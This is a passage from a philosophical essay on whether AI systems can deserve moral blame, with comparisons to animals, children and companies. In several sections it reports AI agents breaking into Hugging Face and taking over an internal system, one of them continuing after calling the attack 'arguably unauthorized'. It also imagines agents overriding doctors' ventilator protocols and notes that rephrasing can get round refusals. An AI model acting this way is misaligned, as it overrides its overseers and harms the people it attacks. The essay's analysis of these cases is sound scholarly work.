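One objection is that a computer running a fixed program never has more than one course of action open to it. List answers that this depends on the level of description. A complete description of a machine's circuits may leave only one possible next step. But many different circuit states fit the same description of the machine's goals and information, so that description can leave several next steps open. List thinks the second level is the one that matters for choice, because people explain actions in terms of goals and information.

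List would defend finding freedom by leaving out detail by saying that courts and social scientists do the same for human beings, whose brains might also follow fixed laws. He notes that in a recent survey almost 60 percent of professional philosophers thought free will was compatible with determinism, the view that earlier conditions fix everything that happens. His account does not make every device free. There is no need to suppose that a thermostat chooses when to turn on the heating, because a simpler mechanical explanation works just as well.

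List does not claim that any existing AI system has free will, and he thinks free will is not enough for moral responsibility. Great apes probably have free will, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. His account therefore gives a reason to reject the third premise, but it does not show that any machine deserves blame.

A defender of the programming argument might reply that a developer trains a model to have a certain character, whereas nobody designs a child's genes and parents have limited control over how a child turns out. The defender could then revise the third premise to state that no being deserves blame for acts that come from a character someone else deliberately gave it.

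But people, like machines, can owe their characters to somebody else's plan. Suppose two swindlers raise their daughter to be a swindler, and at forty she cheats a widow out of her savings. Many people would blame the parents as well, and some would judge the daughter less harshly, but few would excuse her completely. Now suppose a surgeon secretly alters an honest woman's brain while she sleeps, and she wakes up wanting to cheat widows. If she cheats one that morning, most people would probably blame the surgeon and not her. One important difference is that the daughter had years to question what her parents taught her, while the surgeon bypassed the honest woman's judgement.

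If that difference explains the two verdicts, deliberate shaping excuses a being only when it leaves the being no chance to reconsider. Training an AI model resembles both cases. A new model is like a child in that it has no earlier character for training to override. But developers adjust the model's insides directly, as the surgeon did, and can continue until it behaves as they want. Whether training excuses the model would then depend on whether the model can weigh what training gave it against other reasons and sometimes act on those reasons instead. The reply about deliberate shaping also fits the Hugging Face attack rather badly, because nobody set out to make models that would attack a company.

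### Sampling, optimising and choosing

Two papers from 2026 give narrower reasons to think that today's language models are not responsible for what they do. These reasons concern how the models work, not just the fact that somebody else made them, so they do not excuse humans in the same way.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the system then picks one, often partly at random. Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this process involves no choice. He thinks a responsible agent must be able to make commitments and answer for them. To do that, its thoughts must mean something to it, and it must be able to regard its acts as its own. Keshet denies that language models meet either condition. He compares a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard with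 a thermometer that wrongly reads 22 degrees. The person is mistaken, but the thermometer is merely faulty, because the number means something only to the people who read it. In his view, a language model's sentences also mean something only to the people who read them.

Keshet is right that picking at random is not choosing, but List's account of free will doesn't depend on randomness. List says he chooses to order a drink without alcohol even though his friends can predict that he will. Developers can also set a model to always take the most probable token, which removes the randomness but doesn't settle whether the model chooses. Keshet's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that nothing means anything to the model.

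List's point about levels of description applies to language models too. An account of neurons firing leaves out the reasons a person has, so an account of token probabilities cannot by itself show that a model has none. List also cites research by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found parts of language models that reliably encode places and times. Keshet can answer that the researchers, not the model, take these states to be about places. He insists that even the right kind of complex organisation would not show that a system's states meant anything to it. But he gives no way to tell from outside when a being's states do mean something to it, so it is hard to be as sure as he is that a language model's do not.

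Keshet adds that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves and remain responsible, but a person who admits a contradiction can be expected to remember it later. Although a model may withdraw one of the claims when a user points out the conflict, nobody can hold it to the correction if it keeps no memory between conversations. That is a good reason to doubt that such a model makes commitments, though developers could give it a lasting memory.

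Keshet describes only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict human text. Radha Sarma's *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) concentrates on a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings as a single score, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Sarma argues that a system built this way cannot respond to norms, because a single score allows any value to be traded for another. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user is worth 101, the model will give up accuracy. In Sarma's view, a being that responds to norms must treat some acts as forbidden whatever it might gain, and must be able to stop when it is about to commit one. Sarma compares an autopilot with a human pilot when their instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps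 calculating the best course from useless readings, while the pilot recognises that continuing is not permissible.

Sarma argues that when a language model refuses a request, the refusal is only a heavily weighted habit, not a sign that the model treats the act as forbidden. This is why users can sometimes get round a refusal with clever wording. On this view, larger and more capable models would have the same defect, and only a different design could remove it, one with some control separate from the pursuit of a score.

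However, a model may not work the same way after training as it did during training. Sarma considers the objection that evolution optimised humans too, and replies that it left people with mechanisms that do not themselves aim at reproductive success. People eat sugar because they like it, not because they have calculated how it will affect their number of descendants. The same could be true of a trained model. Developers use the score to change the model during training, but the model doesn't normally use the score when it answers a question. It runs whatever mechanisms training left in it, and some of these might work as firm limits. Researchers would have to look inside models to find out, because training on a single score doesn't rule such limits in or out.

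Responsibility also probably doesn't require limits that nothing can outweigh. Someone who would lie to save a life weighs honesty against something else, and nobody thinks she therefore can't deserve blame. Sarma could reply that she is able to treat a limit as absolute even if she never does. But Sarma concedes that outside observation can't prove that a being has this ability, and claims only that it can show the ability is absent. Sarma's evidence that language models lack it includes flattery and invented facts, but people also flatter and make things up.

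### The pointlessness argument

1. Blame is justified only if it can serve its purpose.
2. The purpose of blame is to make a wrongdoer feel guilty or suffer.
3. Machines cannot feel guilty or suffer.
4. Therefore blaming a machine is never justified.

The first premise confuses whether blame is useful with whether it is deserved. Nobody can make the emperor Nero feel guilty now, but if he had Rome burned, he deserves blame for it. A defender can reply that Nero was capable of guilt when he was alive, whereas a machine never is. The premise then becomes that only beings capable of guilt can deserve blame, which is a version of the consciousness argument. This leaves the pointlessness argument with only a practical doubt about whether blaming a machine could do anything useful. The answer depends on what blame is for, and the second premise gives only one possible purpose.

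If blame is meant to bring about deserved suffering, a machine without feelings cannot receive it. Véliz says that punishing robots would be "mere staging". Locking a robot in a cell would punish it only if it valued freedom. A machine with goals may lose something when people stop it from pursuing them, but a loss it does not feel is not suffering. Semler partly agrees, holding that a nonconscious agent could be praiseworthy but that it would make no sense to praise it in order to make it happy. Blaming it in order to make it feel guilty would presumably make no sense either.

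Blame can also be the injured party's demand that the wrongdoer explain himself, admit the wrong and perhaps make amends. A language model can already reply when asked why it did something, but the reply may not give the real cause. Sarma cites research in which models produced convincing reasoning for conclusions they had reached for other reasons, such as how the user framed the question. People give false accounts of their reasons too, and later models may give more accurate ones, so this looks like a problem better machines could overcome.

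In *Asymmetric Communication*, Enzo Fenoglio (2026) describes a problem that machines could not overcome by becoming more capable. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, he argues that making a commitment depends on having a certain standing among others. They can challenge what a speaker says, impose sanctions and stop accepting the speaker's word, and the speaker has to bear the consequences. A chatbot has no such standing, so on his view its promise not to repeat a mistake does not bind it.

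But if standing depends on how people treat a machine, they might be able to give it standing by treating it differently. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do this. Companies already answer for what they do without having feelings of their own, although they are made up of people who have feelings. So people could in principle demand an answer from a machine, if it could report its real reasons and they could hold it to what it said. It is less clear that sanctions would mean anything to a machine that felt nothing.

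Machines can already be corrected. Turing described a simple learning machine that became less likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a punishment signal, and he noted that this did not presuppose any feelings. Blaming a machine would not be pointless if correction were the whole purpose of blame, but Bennett's argument that the two differ applies here too. Scolding is also not a good way to correct a chatbot, since it often affects only the rest of that conversation.

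Véliz also objects on practical grounds that blaming algorithms would let the people who build and use them escape blame. That may be a good reason not to blame machines, but it is irrelevant to whether a machine could deserve blame.

### If machines became conscious or came to reason well

If machines became conscious, the consciousness argument would fail, because its third premise would be false. Véliz would also require them to feel pleasure and pain, so a machine that experienced only colours and sounds would not be enough. The pointlessness argument would fail too if the machine could suffer or feel guilty. Neither change would by itself make the machine blameworthy, because a being can feel a great deal and still have no idea of right and wrong.

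If the consciousness argument is sound, a machine that reasoned well but was not conscious would still not deserve blame. Véliz rejects the suggestion that algorithms would be moral agents if they were clever enough, because a being can be very intelligent without caring about anyone. But if Semler is right that the argument's second premise is false, a machine that felt nothing could deserve blame once it reasoned well enough about right and wrong. Better reasoning would also help a machine answer for its acts, which would weaken the pointlessness argument for anyone who thinks of blame as a demand for an answer. Keshet's objection would no longer apply if good reasoning included making commitments and standing by them, though he denies that systems of the present kind could do this.

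The soul argument would survive both changes, unless believers took feeling or understanding as a sign that God had given the machine a soul. The general programming argument would survive too, because the character of a conscious machine that reasoned perfectly would still come from its design and training. But that argument also applies to people, so it can't justify blaming them while excusing machines. Sarma's version applies only to machines, and would stop applying only if developers stopped building them to maximise a score, or if researchers found that training had left firm limits in them.

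## Animals, children and companies as comparisons for machines that reason

Whether better reasoning would make a machine blameworthy depends partly on the kind of reasoning. Animal-like reasoning involves learning and pursuing a goal flexibly, without a grasp of moral reasons. A fox that raids a dustbin can learn to lift a new latch, and if someone weighs the lid down, it will try the house next door. Human-like reasoning adds a grasp of moral reasons. A hungry man who finds food in a stranger's kitchen can recognise that it belongs to someone else, weigh that against his hunger, and answer to the owner for his decision.

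People have long had to decide who should answer for animals, children and companies. Each has some of the capacities of an ordinary adult and lacks others, so comparing them helps to show which capacities matter. A machine could plan a burglary better than any human and still reason like a fox if the owner's rights entered its plans only as an obstacle, so cleverness does not distinguish human reasoning from a fox's.

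### Recognising a reason and acting on it

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offered a way to make the comparison in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), where they argued that moral responsibility requires "guidance control". *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* explains that someone can have this control over an act even if she could not have done anything else, as long as the process that led to the act was responsive to her reasons. John Locke imagined a man who happily stays in a room to talk to a friend, unaware that the door is locked. He could not have left, but he stays because he wants to, and the same thinking would have led him to try the door if he had smelled smoke.

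Reasons-responsiveness has two parts, recognising reasons and acting on them. An accountant who pads her expenses knows that it is stealing, so she recognises the reason against it. She would stop if an auditor sat down at the next desk, so she can also act on a reason. She is responsible even though she ignored the reasons she had. A man whose arm knocks over a vase during a seizure is not responsible, because no reason would have made a difference.

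Fischer and Ravizza set a stricter requirement for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The reasons a person recognises must form a pattern that others can understand, and some must be moral. Someone who saw a £50 fine as a reason not to park on the pavement, but not a £100 fine, would fail this test. For acting on reasons, it is enough that the same process would, in some possible situation, lead the person to act on at least one good reason to do otherwise. They keep this requirement weak so that people who know better and do wrong anyway still count as responsible.

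Some critics think Fischer and Ravizza's theory is too weak. Alfred Mele described a man with such severe agoraphobia that he would not go next door for his daughter's wedding, though he would run out if the house caught fire. The theory seems to make him responsible for missing the wedding, because one good reason would move him. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility takes much more control than the theory requires. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, object that the theory can hold someone responsible for ignoring a reason he was unable to recognise. These objections concern how much responsiveness is enough, so the two parts can still serve as a measure.

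The process must also be the person's own, a condition that *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* calls ownership. A woman whose brain a surgeon secretly altered might not meet it, even if her new way of thinking responded well to reasons. Neither condition mentions consciousness or requires that the act had no earlier causes. Fischer writes in *My Way Precis* that people's status as responsible agents should not depend on the theories of physicists. On this view, a machine would not escape responsibility merely because its design and training caused what it did, although its developers' influence might cast doubt on whether the process was its own.

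### A dog that bites

Hardly anyone doubts that dogs are conscious. When a dog bites a postman, people may shout at it, muzzle it or have it put down, but they do not hold it morally responsible. The law may make its keeper pay. Consciousness is therefore not enough for moral responsibility, though it could still be necessary.

A dog responds to some reasons. If it is biting a postman, it might let go for a piece of liver or because its owner shouted, but telling it that the man was only doing his job would achieve nothing. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) similarly explains that people do not hold animals responsible because, although some animals pursue goals, they cannot judge what is right or wrong and act on that judgement.

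In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands argues that some animals are "moral subjects", meaning that they sometimes act for moral reasons. He does not think they are moral agents or that anyone should hold them responsible. He discusses a case in which a vehicle hit a dog on a busy Chilean highway and another dog wove through the traffic to drag it to safety.

Rowlands argues that the rescuing dog's distress is about the injured dog, and is fitting only if the injured dog's suffering really is bad. The rescuing dog cannot think "this is bad", but its emotion tracks whether that is true and moves it to help. It therefore acts for a moral reason that it can neither state nor examine. Rowlands thinks responsibility also requires understanding what one is doing, what is likely to follow and how to evaluate it. In IAI's interview *Animal Morality*, he adds that people often act as the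 dog did. Someone who jumps into a pond to save a drowning child does not reflect first, and stopping to reflect might be wrong.

Philosophers have criticised this view from two sides. Christine Korsgaard and others think that moral action requires the ability to reflect on one's motives, so in their view Rowlands asks too little. In her review of his book, *Can Animals Be Moral?*, Pierce agrees with him that reflection is not essential, but finds it odd that a book on this subject says so little about animals themselves. She and the ethologist Marc Bekoff had already gone further than Rowlands, arguing that animals are moral agents within their own communities.

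*Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon, 2024) raises a dilemma for Rowlands. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly defends a theory that people deserve praise or blame for the moral concern their acts show, whether or not they reflect. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery because he sees Jim as a friend and a person, and he deserves praise for this even though he believes he is doing wrong. Under this theory, if the dog's distress is moral concern, the dog deserves praise too, and a chimpanzee that brutally kills an infant may deserve blame. If the chimpanzee does not deserve blame, perhaps neither animal's motives are as moral as Rowlands claims. Arpaly avoids the problem by denying that dogs can grasp such things as respect for persons. Delon leans towards a compromise in which people may admire or deplore an animal's character but should not demand that the animal answer to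 them.

The dilemma is convincing only to someone who accepts a theory like Arpaly's, as Delon acknowledges. Rowlands can avoid it by using Fischer and Ravizza's measure, which distinguishes reacting to something morally important from recognising it as a reason. The dog responds to suffering in front of it, but it presumably could not weigh that suffering against a promise or see that the same consideration applies to a stranger a hundred miles away.

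A language model that refuses to help people hurt one another might detect harm as reliably as the dog detects distress and, like the dog, not recognise what it detects as a reason to act. If it felt nothing, it would not be a moral subject in Rowlands's sense either, because emotions move such subjects to act.

### Pigs in the dock

European courts once tried animals for crimes. Newcastle University's *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (2019) reports that Evans's 1906 book of the same name documents nearly 200 cases from the Middle Ages to the mid-eighteenth century. The book's frontispiece shows a crowd watching the execution of a sow, dressed in a jacket and trousers, that had been charged with murdering a small child. Retrospect Journal's *Murderous Pigs and Ex-Communicated Rats* reports that both secular and church courts heard such cases, and that the penalties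 were execution and excommunication.

Evans separates the trials of domestic animals from those of vermin, and discusses the legal historian Karl von Amira's distinction between proceedings meant to punish and proceedings meant to prevent. A court could hang a sow for what she had done, but proceedings against a swarm of weevils aimed to make it leave, since hanging it was impossible.

Scholars disagree about what animal trials were for. Beirnes (1994), in *The Law is an Ass*, describes them as the practical result of a belief that animals could commit crimes against humans. In one case that fits this view well, a court tried a man and his she-ass together for bestiality. The local priest testified that he had known the ass for four years and that she had always been virtuous. The court sentenced the man and acquitted the ass because she was a victim of violence and had not taken part of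 her own free will.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who retells the case in *Bugs and Beasts Before the Law*, argues that revenge cannot have been the only motive for such trials, and points out that courts also heard cases against inanimate objects. WorldHistory.us gives another explanation, that people treated frightening accidents as crimes to feel they had some control over them.

More than one of these explanations may be right, since the trials took place over about five centuries in different kinds of court. The evidence is narrower than the number of books suggests, because scholars have relied heavily on Evans. The acquittal of the ass suggests that at least one court took an animal's will into account. The cases against objects suggest that people could hold a trial without believing that the accused had understood anything. So putting an AI system on trial would not by itself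 show that anyone thought the system could recognise a reason.

### Children and the age of criminal responsibility

Unlike dogs, most children will become moral agents. Strawson wrote that because children only gradually become capable of moral attitudes, their parents' treatment of them is a shifting compromise between managing them and holding them to account. A father may tell a three-year-old that biting her brother was wrong, and ask her to say sorry, before she fully understands what either means.

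The two parts of reasons-responsiveness help explain why responsibility comes in degrees. Delon reports a proposal by D. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson that people are more responsible the better they recognise reasons and act on them. David DeGrazia suggests that a being is responsible for acts where it can understand the rule, roughly what the rule is for, and what happens if someone breaks it. On this view, a six-year-old could be fairly responsible for hitting a friend but hardly at all for telling a stranger when the house will be empty.

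Criminal law has to set a fixed age of responsibility, although this development is gradual. The minimum age is ten in England and Wales and fourteen in Germany. German courts can convict someone aged fourteen to seventeen only if he was mature enough to see that the act was wrong and to behave accordingly, which closely matches Fischer and Ravizza's two parts. A minimum age also reflects views about what trials and punishment do to children, so the four-year difference does not mean that English children mature sooner.

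Rowlands argues that a being can have moral motives without being responsible for what it does. His example is the two ten-year-old boys who abducted, tortured and murdered the toddler James Bulger in England in 1993. He thinks their motives were plainly evil, although they were too young to be responsible. Delon replies that a court did hold them responsible. They were just old enough to be prosecuted under English law, and prosecutors at the time also had to prove that a child of that age knew his act was seriously wrong. The case therefore gives Rowlands little support, though a critic of English law could still say the boys should not have stood trial.

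Delon adds that adults have a special reason to judge children's motives early, because doing so helps children become responsible. This reason does not apply to dogs, but it might apply to machines. If holding a machine to account made it better at recognising moral reasons and acting on them, people could have some reason to do so before it fully deserved blame. However, developers change a model's character by retraining it, so training resembles a child's upbringing more closely than a customer's complaint does.

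Some adults have only one of the two parts, or less of both. A man with an addiction may recognise the reasons to stop but still find it very hard to act on them. Hanna Pickard argues for treating such people as responsible without blaming them, partly for their own good. Someone with advanced dementia may no longer recognise the reasons. Delon argues that psychopaths have the first part but not the second, while Véliz would say they have neither. All these people are conscious, and some are highly intelligent, yet there is a case for holding them less responsible than other adults.

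### Companies without feelings

A company seems to be the opposite of the dog, because it has no feelings but people hold it responsible anyway. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this practice in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent modestly, as something that represents how things are, has goals, and pursues them in light of what it represents. List thinks a company, unlike a crowd of pedestrians, meets this definition because economists need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does.

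An agent in this sense is not yet fit to be held responsible. List sets three further conditions:

- It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and those judgements can guide what it does.
- It has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- It has control over its choices.

The first condition covers both parts of reasons-responsiveness. List thinks a well-organised company can meet it through, for example, an ethics committee or a compliance department. Pettit calls such a company "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge its actions with reasons and expect reasons in return.

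It may seem that the people in a company must hold all of its responsibility between them. List and Pettit deny this, partly because a group can reach a judgement that none of its members shares. Suppose a drug company will release a drug only if the trials were sound, the factory is clean and the label is clear. Three managers vote on each condition:

| Manager | Trials sound? | Factory clean? | Label clear? | Should the company release it? |
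|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If company policy is to follow the majority on each condition, the company releases the drug even though every manager thinks it should not. The managers may be at fault for following the policy when they could see what the result would be. List accepts that people are responsible for their parts in carrying out, authorising or designing what a group does. But he thinks their shares may not add up to as much responsibility as one person would bear for doing the same thing alone.

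List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very bad safety standards, but the courts held no one responsible to an extent that seemed to match the harm. List warns against concluding from this alone that the company was responsible, because in some cases, such as an unforeseeable stampede that injures people in a town centre, perhaps nobody is to blame. The ferry company is a better candidate for blame because it was an organised agent that could have judged its own procedures and changed them.

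*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) extends the argument to machines. List suggests that a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people instead of electronics. If a company can be fit to be held responsible, he sees no reason in principle why a computer could not be. Consciousness is not one of his conditions for responsibility, although he thinks a being needs it, or at least the potential for it, to matter morally for its own sake. In 2021, he did not think existing AI systems met the conditions for responsibility.

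List also proposed that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring "moral" AI would be too onerous, because the requirement would be technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that communities can hold an AI agent culpable because doing so is useful, whether or not anyone considers it conscious. That would give the agent a practical status without showing that it deserved blame.

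Much of the resistance to List's comparison comes from the suspicion that a company is responsible only because of the people in it. When someone writes to complain that a factory is poisoning a river, the company can respond because an employee reads the letter, understands what poisoning means and perhaps feels ashamed. A computer has no such employee. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole can respond to reasons, by whatever mechanism, so a machine would just need a different one.

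This reply works only if responsibility requires nothing more than responding to reasons, which the critic doubts. Every company people have held responsible so far has had conscious people in it. Companies therefore show at most that an agent can be responsible without a consciousness of its own, not that it can be responsible when no part of it is conscious.

A harder test would be a company that replaced its staff with AI systems one at a time until nobody was left. If it still answered complaints and changed its conduct as well as it had before, List would have reason to say that it was as responsible as ever. His critics would say that it had stopped being responsible at some point, and they would need to explain when.

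Others dispute the comparison's premise that a company can itself be responsible. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that neither robots nor groups can be morally responsible, and Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, questions whether groups exist as agents. If they are right, people who blame a company are blaming its members or speaking loosely, and we can learn little about machines from the practice.

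### Where AI agents stood in 2026

The table below compares these cases. The entries describe typical members of each group, and "disputed" marks those on which informed people disagree.

| Case | Feels | Pursues goals | Grasps moral reasons | Can answer for itself | Responsibility usually assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes | Yes | No (disputed) | No | None to the dog |
| Child of four | Yes | Yes | A little | A little | Slight, and growing with age |
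| Child of ten | Yes | Yes | Largely | Largely | Partial; criminal responsibility varies by country |
| Adult psychopath | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Usually full in law; morally disputed |
| Ordinary adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Company | No | Yes (disputed) | Disputed | Yes, through its staff | Legal liability; moral responsibility disputed |
| AI agent in 2026 | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Mainly to its developer or user, though many people also blame the machine |

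For AI agents, only the entry for goals is fairly certain, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face clearly pursued goals. People still disagree about whether such systems feel anything, although most of the AI researchers Dreksler and colleagues surveyed in 2024 thought it very unlikely that any did.

The July attack offers some evidence about whether the agents respond to moral reasons. If the agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" meant it, it recognised a moral reason and failed to act on it, as the accountant did. If the few agents that refused to take part ran on the same model, the process behind the attack could sometimes lead to a refusal. Fischer and Ravizza require little more than that for the second part of their measure. But the few refusals might have come from randomness in how the model chooses words, not from a response to a reason.

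Researchers could learn more about how a model responds to reasons by running it repeatedly on the same task and changing only the harm at stake, such as whether the break-in would expose test answers or shut down a hospital's records. They cannot do this with the accountant, because nobody can repeat her morning and change only the size of the theft. If the model refused more often as the harm grew, however researchers worded the instructions, its refusals would show the kind of pattern that Fischer and Ravizza look for. They would not show it if the wording mattered more than the harm, and Sarma's point that clever phrasing can get round a refusal is some evidence that this is true of present models. Keshet would not accept even a perfect pattern as proof that the model understood the reasons, just as a dog's reliable kindness does not prove that the dog understands them.

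Unlike a dog, an AI agent can give an explanation when asked, though its explanation, like a person's, may be false. The bigger difference between an agent and an adult may be whether they can keep a promise afterwards. The accountant's employer can ask her a year later whether she has kept her promise to stop. The research model that OpenAI deactivated after the July attack could not keep such a promise even if it had made one.

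## Where the blame goes when the machine cannot bear it

The model that OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face attack cannot pay for the damage, and nobody can usefully ask it for an apology. Whether or not people think it makes sense to blame the model, they still have to decide which humans should answer for the attack. The obvious candidates are those who built the machine, sold it or switched it on. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns for itself, none of these people might deserve the blame.

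### Machines that their makers cannot predict

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the rule that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they control it. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. A manufacturer hands control to the user by telling her what the machine will do, and even a candle has an unwritten manual. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

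Matthias thinks nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it was sold. The lift also learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors that even a better engineer could not have removed. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. Neither the manufacturer nor the child's parents taught it to gallop.

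The argument can be set out like this:

1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it.
2. She has enough control only if she can predict what the machine will do.
3. Nobody can predict what a learning machine will do in a particular case.
4. Therefore no human deserves blame for what a learning machine does.

Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. He doesn't expect people to give up machines that learn, so he wants moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

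The weak point is the claim that control requires prediction. A farmer who puts a bull in a field with a public footpath cannot predict which walker it will charge, or when, but people still blame him because he could foresee that it might charge somebody. The lift's manufacturer likewise knows that some passengers will have a long wait. Matthias replies, correctly, that a statistical forecast does not guarantee against errors, but people often blame one another for taking foreseeable risks without requiring a guarantee. He also accepts that a manufacturer could be responsible for failing to warn buyers about the dangers. He treats this as a separate point, though a victim may well think it is the main one.

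The remaining gap is smaller and consists of harms that nobody could foresee and risks that people knew about and reasonably accepted. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available. Its designers made sure that it hardly ever misses a cancer, even though this means it sometimes tells healthy people that they are ill. It is hard to find anyone at fault for these false alarms. Older technology produces such cases too. Matthias mentions a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Learning machines may make such cases more common, and some of the results may look much more like crimes than accidents.

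### A robot that bombs prisoners

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error or confusion in its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge when a machine does it.

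Sparrow rules out blaming the programmers because the weapon makes its own decisions, and the more it decides for itself, the less its acts are theirs. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes his conclusions about the commanding officer and the machine. An army could hold the officer responsible, but he would then sometimes be entirely responsible for acts he could not control. Sparrow thinks nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.

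Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. He thinks an army owes its enemies at least that much respect, and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. He accepts that any war includes accidents without a culprit, but thinks it wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. So he concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, whereas Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines.

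Sparrow's case depends on the principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That principle is too strong even for human agents. An officer who puts a soldier he knows to be murderous in charge of prisoners shares the blame if the soldier kills them, although the soldier chose to do it. The principle is also about agents that govern themselves. A weapon that picks its targets in ways nobody can predict is autonomous in the engineer's sense, but it may not be a wrongdoer that could be blamed instead of the officer. Sparrow himself expects even advanced machines to fall somewhere between simple devices and full moral agents, and he gives little reason to apply the principle to such machines.

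Others have tried to show that the army can always find somebody to hold responsible. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility and can do the same for robots. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts in advance for whatever the robots do. This could settle who has to explain, apologise and resign, just as a government minister may resign over a clerk's mistake. It is less clear that it could make anyone deserve blame, since a person cannot become guilty of a murder by volunteering to take responsibility for it.

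### Choosing to switch it on

A more general reply is that there is no gap because a human being always decided to use the machine. Schieman grants that people who let lethal robots loose will, in an obvious sense, bear responsibility for what the robots do. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) contrasts "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think the gap is irresolvable, with "deflationists" such as Königs. Deflationists doubt that the gap is a real problem and think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Another philosopher, Tigard, proposes a "corrective" kind of responsibility that looks forward instead of back.

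The reply works well when the people who switched the machine on knew that it was dangerous. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July after agents had already got online and taken over an internal system. Its staff could have seen that resuming was risky without predicting that the agents would choose Hugging Face. The reply works less well for a nurse who switches on a diagnostic program that her hospital has checked and approved. She decided to use it, but if it makes a mistake she could not have expected, there is nothing she should have done differently. Deployers are often at fault, but the fact that someone deployed a machine does not show that anyone was at fault.

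Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove mathematically that a gap must sometimes exist. They imagine a hospital where AI agents reassign ventilators against the doctors' protocol and a patient dies. They then set four conditions for a fair way of assigning responsibility to individual agents:

- Agents are responsible only for outcomes they helped to cause.
- No agent's share exceeds what that agent could foresee.
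- For every kind of outcome, at least one agent has a substantial share.
- The shares add up to the whole of the responsibility.

They multiply how often a machine does things its supervisor would not approve by how independent its beliefs are of hers. If the product is above a threshold, and humans and machines influence each other in a loop, no assignment can meet all four conditions.

For example, suppose the doctor could foresee 30 percent of what happened, and everyone else involved could foresee another 30 percent between them. If nobody's share of the blame can exceed what they could foresee, at least 40 percent of the blame is left over.

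The result depends on all four conditions, and two are doubtful. Matthias's Mars technician and the stampede that List discusses suggest that some harms have no culprit, in which case the shares of blame need not add up to anything. And if people can be fully to blame for taking a risk whose exact outcome they could not predict, as the farmer is, then what they could foresee does not limit their share in this way. The proof is more useful as a warning about systems that require one responsible person for every harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that courts can already avoid this problem by holding several defendants liable together for a harm that nobody can divide.

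### The wish to punish

Victims may want more than money, even if somebody always pays. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher separates a gap in compensation from a gap in punishment. He thinks the law can close the compensation gap quite easily, for example by making companies pay even when they weren't careless, or by setting up an insurance fund. The punishment gap is harder to close because most people think punishment should go to someone who deserves it.

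Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit to punish, and that robots will cause more harm as their use spreads. But he thinks robots will not deserve punishment, and often their makers won't either. He calls this mismatch between the desire to punish and the lack of a fitting target the retribution gap. He offers three kinds of evidence that people want to punish. People tend to see agents behind events, even where there are none. They punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off, and brain studies suggest they enjoy it. They also tend to base punishments on what the wrongdoer deserves rather than on what would deter others.

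Most of this evidence comes from people's reactions to other people, so the wish may not be as strong when a machine does the harm, but there are signs that it exists. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. They may have been angry with the vans, the companies or both.

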